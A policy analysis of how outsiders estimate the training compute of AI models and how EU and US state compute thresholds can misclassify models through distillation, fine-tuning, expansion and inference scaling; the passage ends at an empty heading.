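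Someone who knows which chips a developer used and how long they ran can usually estimate training compute to within a factor of three. For closed models, outsiders seldom know either. They can measure data centers, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* does with satellite images and permits. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of the time could complete that many in a month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 20 such runs come to more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner might use that compute to train one very large model, run dozens of experiments or serve customers. The size of a site therefore sets only an upper limit on what a developer could have trained there. This helps to rule out small companies, as long as they aren't also renting chips elsewhere.

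Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a better case because the company has talked about its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, working from what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so at 30% to 50% utilisation the run comes to between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (The database has 5.0 × 10²⁶, which implies either higher utilisation or some use of a faster format.)

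That whole range is above the American threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so the estimate of 246 million would have to be 3.5 times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold. An error that large is unlikely but possible, since the estimators describe xAI's public statements as often vague.

### Executives' statements and company accounts

Executives sometimes mention what a model cost to train, and outsiders can convert that into compute by assuming a rental price, speed and utilisation for the chips. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that meant $30 million, at $4 per chip-hour, on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, the result is 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With $60 million, $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, it is 5.4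 × 10²⁵. If the chips also ran in an 8-bit format at twice the speed, it is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The same comment is therefore consistent with estimates from below the EU's threshold to above the American one. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

Anthropic also contacted a writer to say that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to the writer's note, which Willison (2025) posted. If true, this answers the question under state law without the exact number. But the remark was informal, and Anthropic didn't explain what it had counted.

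Comparisons with other models are harder to use. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's figure is an estimate, so the result, 8.4 × 10²⁴, is one too. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵, because Inflection had reported that much for the previous model and the new one performed better. This inference is sensible, and it moved the model from below the EU's threshold to exactly on it. For Mistral Large, the estimators divided a known training cost by a cloud company's prices and got 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the true price per chip-hour had been 15% higher, the estimate would have fallen below the threshold.

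Company accounts are more reliable than remarks, but they cover more than a single model's training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Suppose research and development took $5 billion of it. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, on chips with the same peak speed, that buys 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 36 runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The total does not indicate how Anthropic divided the compute among its models.

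Such ceilings were tighter when budgets were smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, the 2023 budget would have bought about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for all of the company's work that year.

Estimates based on electrical power have the same difficulty. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rented had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert capacity into a number of chips, an estimator has to assume which chips the company bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes the same mix that Nvidia, the main manufacturer, sold that year. For example, if a company added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the estimate would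 be 40,000 of each, with the first type using 60 megawatts and the second 40.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this method to estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and an estimate based on media reports of its $16 billion cloud bill is broadly similar. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because the figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends these estimates to five developers. All these totals combine compute for research, training and inference. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days, so OpenAI has enough compute to train a frontier model, but the total doesn't show which of its models are frontier models.

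### Parameters and data

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters for the architecture-based method. For large proprietary models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) identifies only one source for parameter and token counts, a website of third-party estimates.

Price and speed roughly indicate a model's size, because a larger model needs more computation and memory for every token it produces. But a company may sell at a loss or charge a premium, and it can run the same model faster on better chips. The text a model returns can also help estimate its size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used such text to put lower bounds on the size of 21 closed models, after getting valid lower bounds for all 16 sparse open models it tried. Deriving a minimum for training compute from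 a minimum size also requires a minimum number of training tokens and, for a sparse model, the number of active parameters.

A related open model can fill some of these gaps. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, but its weights are known to number about a trillion, and Alibaba has published the weights of a smaller relative with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Epoch AI puts the smaller model at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-Max learned from as many tokens and had the same share of active parameters, about 9%, its training compute would be:

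6 × (9.4 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If only 4% of the model's parameters were active, the estimate would be about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the model is over the EU's threshold therefore depends on its share of active parameters, which can't be determined from this comparison. The database lists 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure Speculative.

Related models can also be misleading. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, yet their training compute estimates differ by a factor of 13. No one seems to have measured how accurate this method is for closed models, but errors in the parameter count and the token count multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of four.

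### Benchmark scores

When none of these inputs is available, analysts can estimate compute from the model's performance. Epoch AI collected scores on standard tests for models of known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve for each test, showing how scores rise with compute. It then used each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and took the median of these estimates across all the tests.

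This is the only method whose error anyone has measured properly. The researchers removed one known model or family at a time, refitted the curves and estimated the missing values. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The table shows the seven comparisons.

| Model removed | True compute in FLOP | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
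| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

Two of the seven estimates wrongly put a model above the EU's threshold, even though the average error was only 2.2. Seven comparisons are also very few, and all of them involve models whose developers published their training details.

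As training methods improve, newer models can reach the same score with less compute, so old curves overestimate how much they used. The researchers tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and they did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out too late. They also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their scores by using more inference compute. Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the best-tested method no longer works for the models that matter most to a regulator.

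### Turning a range into a probability

Suppose a developer has released a model and said nothing about its training. From press reports and satellite images, an analyst concludes that it used 50,000 to 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 30% to 50% utilisation, for 60 to 120 days. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives the range:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

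100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 10,368,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Even the low end of the range is nearly eight times the EU's threshold. The American threshold of 10²⁶ falls inside the range, so the analyst can only estimate how likely the model is to exceed it, which requires a probability distribution over the range.

One reasonable choice is to treat the range as a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above, and to assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the compute follows a bell curve. This distribution suits an estimate made by multiplying uncertain inputs, because it makes the true value as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

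The base-10 logarithms of the interval's two ends are 25.89 and 26.71. Their midpoint is 26.30, which corresponds to 2.0 × 10²⁶. In a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle. Each side here is 0.41 wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.25. The threshold's logarithm is 26, which is 0.30 below the middle, or about 1.2 standard deviations. About 89% of a bell curve's area is above that point, so the model has about an 89% chance of exceeding the threshold.

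Other assumptions give other answers from the same evidence:

| Assumption | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| Lognormal, range as a 90% interval | 89% |
| Ordinary bell curve, range as a 90% interval | 93% |
| Every value in the range equally likely | 95% |
| Lognormal, with chips, utilisation and days varying independently | 98% |
| Lognormal, but only half the chips trained this model | 50% |
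| Lognormal, same middle value, but a factor of 10 either way | 69% |

A normal distribution is a poor choice because it assigns about a 1% probability to negative compute. Treating every value as equally likely puts most of the probability on the upper part of the range, because the interval from 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ is much wider than the one from 0.8 to 1 × 10²⁶.

The fourth assumption affects the width of the range. The low end requires the fewest chips, the worst utilisation and the shortest run together. If the three inputs vary independently and each of their ranges is a 90% interval, that combination is rare, and the 90% interval for the total narrows to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶. But the inputs may not be independent. If the analyst took the chip count and the dates from the same boastful interview, both figures are probably wrong in the same direction.

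The most damaging error comes from a possibility that the ranges left out. If the developer used half of its cluster for something else, the median estimate drops to 10²⁶ and the chance that the model exceeds the threshold drops to 50%. If the developer trained in an 8-bit format at twice the speed, that chance rises to 99%. An analyst should publish the assumptions with the probability, and spend more time on how the chips were used than on the shape of the probability distribution.

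### Estimates for named models

The same arithmetic works for the labels in the database. The table shows four models from a version that runs to June 2026. The probabilities are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates and labels, with each label treated as a lognormal 90% interval.

| Model | Estimate in FLOP | Label | 90% interval | Chance above 10²⁵ | Chance above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
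| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 80% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 82% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 9.7 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 49% | 5% |

These labels are coarse. If Anthropic's remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is true, the 21% falls to zero, and the chip-hours for Grok 4 are stronger evidence than 78% suggests.

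DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an estimated training compute 3% below the EU's threshold for the systemic-risk class. The estimate is so uncertain that the model is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it, so a journalist working from the database would be wrong to report that the model is outside the class. Outsiders know even less about its American competitors than about this model, because its weights are open.

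GPT-5 shows why guessing a model's training compute from its name or release date is unreliable. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern, some fifteen times the estimate in the table. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

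The argument rests on a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training produces the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million under the old approach. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, while competitors were gaining on it.

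These are outside estimates of the final training runs only, and OpenAI hasn't published either figure. According to the same article, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its research computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A rule that counted abandoned experiments might rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

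Published estimates can also mislead readers about which model used more compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. Anyone who compared that with the 6.6 × 10²⁵ listed for GPT-5 would conclude that the newer model used slightly more. By May 2026, according to the CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules, the estimate for GPT-4.5 had risen above the American threshold of 10²⁶, though the model had not changed.

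The 2025 article also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The database's later estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10²⁶, fits that prediction. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, there is about an 86% chance that the model's training compute is above 10²⁶.

### What a regulator can do with an estimate

A regulator can use estimates to decide which developers to ask for their compute figures. Asking takes little effort, so a 42% or 49% chance that a model is in the class is ample reason to ask. The regulator can also use estimates to check the reply. If a developer declares 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model whose known chip-hours imply at least 2.7 × 10²⁶, the regulator can ask the developer to explain the discrepancy.

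Proving a violation takes much stronger evidence. Among a hundred models that each have an 89% chance of exceeding the threshold, about eleven would be below it, and their developers would have done nothing wrong. An estimate rated Speculative would have to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁷ for its 90% interval to exclude 10²⁶, and even the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a third of that.

Outside estimators also count compute differently from the law. Epoch AI's main figure includes compute from pre-training and any existing base model, but Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately. The state laws and the European Commission's cumulative rule count fine-tuning towards the total, so even an accurate Epoch figure could be the wrong number to compare with a legal threshold.

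A missing estimate is not evidence that a model is small. The version of the database that runs to June 2026 has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but has figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI acknowledges having limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. If a regulator wrote only to developers with a published estimate near the threshold, it would contact DeepSeek before Google.

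## Models that a compute threshold puts in the wrong class

Even an exact compute figure can put a model in the wrong class, because some developers need much less compute than others to reach the same ability. Anthropic has stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that the American threshold already misses many models from one of the strongest developers.

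In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways a capable model can stay below a threshold. They want to keep thresholds, so they proposed a fix for each loophole.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | None, but a law may leave it out of the count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
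| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to 10 times | Cover every model whose teacher is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| More inference compute | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times as much inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before any known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws have changed since then, and some of the fixes now look different.

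### Distillation

In distillation, a student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training.

The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which was distilled from a Llama model with a fiftieth of the compute. These figures compare only compute, and a student trained with less compute may also perform worse. In a comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At that rate, a student trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match an ordinary model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The saving is well demonstrated for small models but is a projection for frontier models, since the paper has no example of a student that matched a teacher above that threshold.

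EU law counts part of the work of distillation. Suppose a developer has a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The teacher writes 5 trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per parameter per token, and a student with 100 billion parameters learns from them:

Writing the data: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

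The student's total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Adding the compute used to train the teacher would bring it to 4.3 × 10²⁵, but the European Commission excludes that compute.

The Commission's position is less clear when a company distills its own model. It treats a provider's later work as part of the same model and mentions distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart, so the student might inherit the teacher's class. Yet it also excludes the teacher's compute when teacher and student count as the same model, which suggests that the student would not.

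In the EU, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its compute. For now, though, providers must notify the Commission only about models that meet the compute thresholds, so the Commission may not notice a capable distilled model that falls below them.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. State law partly covers this case. Training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must also report on risks from using the teacher internally. But the student isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it without the transparency report that the law requires for frontier models.

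Both proposed fixes have problems. A law that covered every student of a large teacher would cover a hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a chatbot's answers, and the hobbyist might not know it, because the teacher's compute is usually secret. Dividing the threshold by ten avoids this, but the law must then define how much distillation triggers the lower figure, because text written by AI models is now so common online that a developer can train on some by accident.

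A regulator would also need to know that distillation took place. The EU's template for public training summaries helps a little. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), it has one field for the general-purpose models on the market that a provider used to generate synthetic data, and another for models not on the market, including the provider's own.

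### New York's deleted clauses

New York legislated against this gap and removed the clause three months later. In the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if its own compute cost was above $5 million.

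The $5 million minimum would have exempted the hobbyist. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause therefore covered student models trained with as little as a twenty-eighth of the compute of an ordinary frontier model, so a student model trained with a tenth of that compute would still have been covered.

The act's definition of distillation covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. A developer that used a larger model to score a smaller model's attempts during reinforcement learning could therefore argue that the clause did not apply. The definition also required the trained model to be smaller than the model it learned from and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Outsiders could seldom check the models' sizes, and the act had no test for similarity. The act defined compute cost as the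 cost of the final training run, which would probably leave out the cost of generating the training data with the larger model.

The act's duties also applied only to a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $10 million would have trained a frontier model but had no duties under the act. In practice, the distillation clause mostly covered large companies that distilled their own models.

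The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to the bill as a whole, saying it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of 27 March 2026 removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost floor. The clause may have been removed simply because California had no equivalent.

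Removing the distillation clause made the class smaller, while removing the cost floor could make it larger, though not at today's prices. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so any model over the compute threshold would also have passed the floor. If the price of renting a chip fell below about $1.44 an hour, the old law would have excluded some models that the new one covers.

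Other legislators have copied the original. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that HB 4098, a bill proposed in Arizona, has the same compute, cost and distillation criteria. Unless the bill changes the definition of a large developer, it will have the same gap.

### Fine-tuning and the EU's one-third rule

Pistillo and Villalobos accept that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's general abilities without adding to them. But they worry that a developer could stop training just below a threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning.

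Their 15% rule is meant to separate the two. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model. In the data they used, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error also varies randomly by about 1%, so they required an improvement of 2%, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

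The 15% rule is a sensible way to detect disguised pre-training, but it detects danger poorly. The paper mentions a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Adopting the rule now would also weaken American law. The state definitions count all of the developer's fine-tuning, so a model that a developer trains with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes with another 10²⁵ is a frontier model. It would not be one under the 15% rule, because the fine-tuning adds only 10.5%.

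State law has a different gap when two companies train a model in turn. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the resulting model is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so on the plainest reading the model has no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

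Under the European Commission's rule, a company that significantly modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This rule depends on a number that the original developer may not disclose. If the modifier can't be expected to know the number and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10²³). The table gives the triggers for two invented models, with costs based on the same assumptions as before.

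| Original model | Trigger if its compute is known | Trigger if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic-risk | 2 × 10²⁵ (about $28 million) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (about $4.6 million) |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not systemic-risk | 3 × 10²⁴ (about $4.2 million) | 3.3 × 10²² (about $46,000) |

A company that spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on modifying the larger model would have provider duties if the developer had kept the model's training compute secret, but not if it had published the figure. Secrecy can thus shift duties onto the modifier without disadvantaging the developer. The modifier has to document only its modification, but a significantly modified systemic-risk model is itself presumed to be a systemic-risk model, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and secure the model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*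 notes that the original provider may have to comply as well.

The problem is smaller in practice than the table suggests. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the one-third mark and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Customers also usually fine-tune closed models through the developer's service. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the developer might count as the modifier in those cases. The fallback therefore matters most for open-weight models, where anyone can count the parameters but the developer may not have disclosed the number of training tokens.

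DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an estimated training compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives a trigger of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, far outside the Commission's 30% margin. If the Commission rejected it as too rough, and the model was not in the systemic-risk class, the trigger would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth as much. The guidelines have no standard for how good a modifier's estimate must be. A modifier would be wise to ask the original developer for the figure and keep a record of any refusal.

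The one-third fraction is a matter of judgement. Under the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more compute reduces prediction error by about 4%, twice the improvement they were looking for. The Commission also has no rule for adding up the compute used by successive modifiers, so three unrelated companies could each add 30% to a model without any of them becoming its provider. A regulator also can't tell from compute whether a modification removes safeguards. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in protections, which may increase the risk far more than the compute involved would suggest.

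### Reusing and expanding a model

A developer can also start a new model from the parameters of an old one. In model expansion, the developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger network and then trains the larger network. It learns faster than a network that starts from random numbers. Pistillo and Villalobos compiled the compute savings from several experiments. One method saved 44.7% for BERT-Base, a small language model from before the chatbot era, and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium. Another method saved 76.4%, but on an image model.

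Reinforcement learning has similar shortcuts. In kickstarting, a trained program guides a new one through the same task. In one experiment, the new program matched a program trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and surpassed its final performance by 42.2%. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier programs to speed up the training of a new one. This cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier program, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. The lower range is more relevant to a developer at the frontier, who wants a better model.

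All these savings were measured in small experiments, so applying them to models near 10²⁶ FLOP is a projection. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* adds three ways to derive a model from a stronger one: quantization (storing the parameters less precisely), pruning (deleting some of them) and sparse upcycling (turning a dense model into a sparse one).

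The law already counts much of the compute used to make models derived from other models. The European Commission adds the compute behind any reused weights to the new model's total. The state definitions include the original training run along with later modifications, so a developer that prunes or quantizes its own frontier model still has a frontier model. However, a distilled model can start with fresh parameters, in which case the teacher model's training run isn't counted.

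Expansion also saves compute, so an expanded model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP across both stages might perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious. This seems the least worthwhile of the four fixes. Any better training method has the same effect, and a separate threshold for each would give developers a reason to dispute which method they had used. Lowering the general threshold as training becomes more efficient would be simpler.

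### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit usually levels off after that, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. Computers can often check answers in those fields, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep one that works.

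Developers have clearly shown that models can perform better when they use more compute to answer, and reasoning models, which do this, are now standard. It is less certain how much training this extra compute can replace, because the estimates come from older models on particular tests. In one set of mathematics problems, ten times as many attempts gave the same improvement as five times as much training.

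Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that cost may limit the problem, since heavy inference makes every request more expensive. Cost is a much stronger limit on a product with millions of users than on deliberate misuse. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with a thousand times the compute costs ten dollars, which would do little to deter someone trying to break into a bank.

Lawmakers have not yet adapted compute thresholds to heavy inference. In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. New York's amended law, which was not part of that comparison, also counts only training compute. Heavy inference alone therefore cannot bring a model over any of these thresholds. Obligations can still apply during deployment, as in the EU, where a provider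 of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing its risks for as long as the model is in use.

The original RAISE Act required large developers to describe how they tested whether a frontier model would become more dangerous if someone ran it "with increased computational resources". The amended act does not list this among the things a developer's safety framework must cover.

*Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes converting extra inference into training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for each request, by the paper's reckoning. If a developer raises that to 10¹⁴, a thousandfold increase, the model might perform as if its training had taken 10²⁶, and the law would treat it accordingly. (The paper's own example raises inference to 10¹⁵ and calls this three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

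Whoever uses a model chooses how much inference compute to use each time, so the conversion would put the same model in the class at one company and outside it at another. The developer of an open-weight model can't control how much inference compute other people use. For mathematics and programming, a saving of 10,000 times would also lower the American threshold to 10²² FLOP, and the paper concedes that regulators could hardly monitor the hundreds of models above that level.

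*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, and cites a report that developers use about four times as much compute for inference as for training. The inference figure is a total across all requests, not the compute for one request. A weak but popular chatbot may use a very large total amount of inference compute, so a threshold on that total would mainly measure popularity.

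Other proposals would regulate the use of models without changing how the law classifies them. Ansari assesses twenty such mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. One proposal in this literature would have cloud providers identify their customers, as banks do. This is simpler for a few customers with long training runs than for millions of small, automated requests. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, but none is adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state. They also depend largely on commercial providers, so they are less effective for open models that people run on their own machines.

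Monitoring may become harder too. Software can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but reinforcement learning already mixes the two, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns may grow more alike.

### Large compute and little risk

On its own, a threshold can also catch models that pose little danger, such as a large specialised model that forecasts the weather or plays chess. Both legal systems mostly exclude these models before applying the threshold. The European Commission puts them out of scope even at 10²⁴ FLOP, along with a music generator that can sing lyrics and so technically produces language. The state laws require a foundation model to have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks, so a weather model would not qualify.

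Models that generate video are harder to classify. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that models trained on several types of data can need more computation than text models. The Commission thinks a text-to-video model may count as general-purpose, although it usually has a narrower range of abilities than a language model. If such a model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, EU law would presume it was a systemic-risk model, and the provider would have to argue otherwise. Misclassification of this kind is plausible, but none of these sources names a video model to which it has happened.

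Inefficient training is a better-supported concern. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. At the same number of parameters, that means roughly a sixth of the compute. If the ratio held for large models, one company might need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach an ability that another reached with 2 × 10²⁵, and only the less efficient company's model would count as a frontier model.

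Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Outside estimates, which are uncertain, put GPT-4.5's training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP and that of its successor, GPT-5, below it.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation, leaving their models more prone to errors, but they give no example. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries more about how many models will exceed the threshold. It cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which would by then be well behind the frontier.

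The harm from wrongly including a model in a regulated class depends on the duties that follow. In New York, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less mainly has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. That is a small burden for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, a provider whose model is wrongly placed in the systemic-risk class has to evaluate the model and protect it from theft, even while the Commission considers the provider's objections.

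Some dangerous models are small and specialised, and lowering a general threshold enough to cover them would also cover many harmless ones. To deal with this, US Treasury rules on investment in Chinese AI companies prohibit certain transactions involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The state frontier laws have no lower threshold for biology, and a model that only designs proteins would probably not be a foundation model anyway.

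### Compute as a first filter

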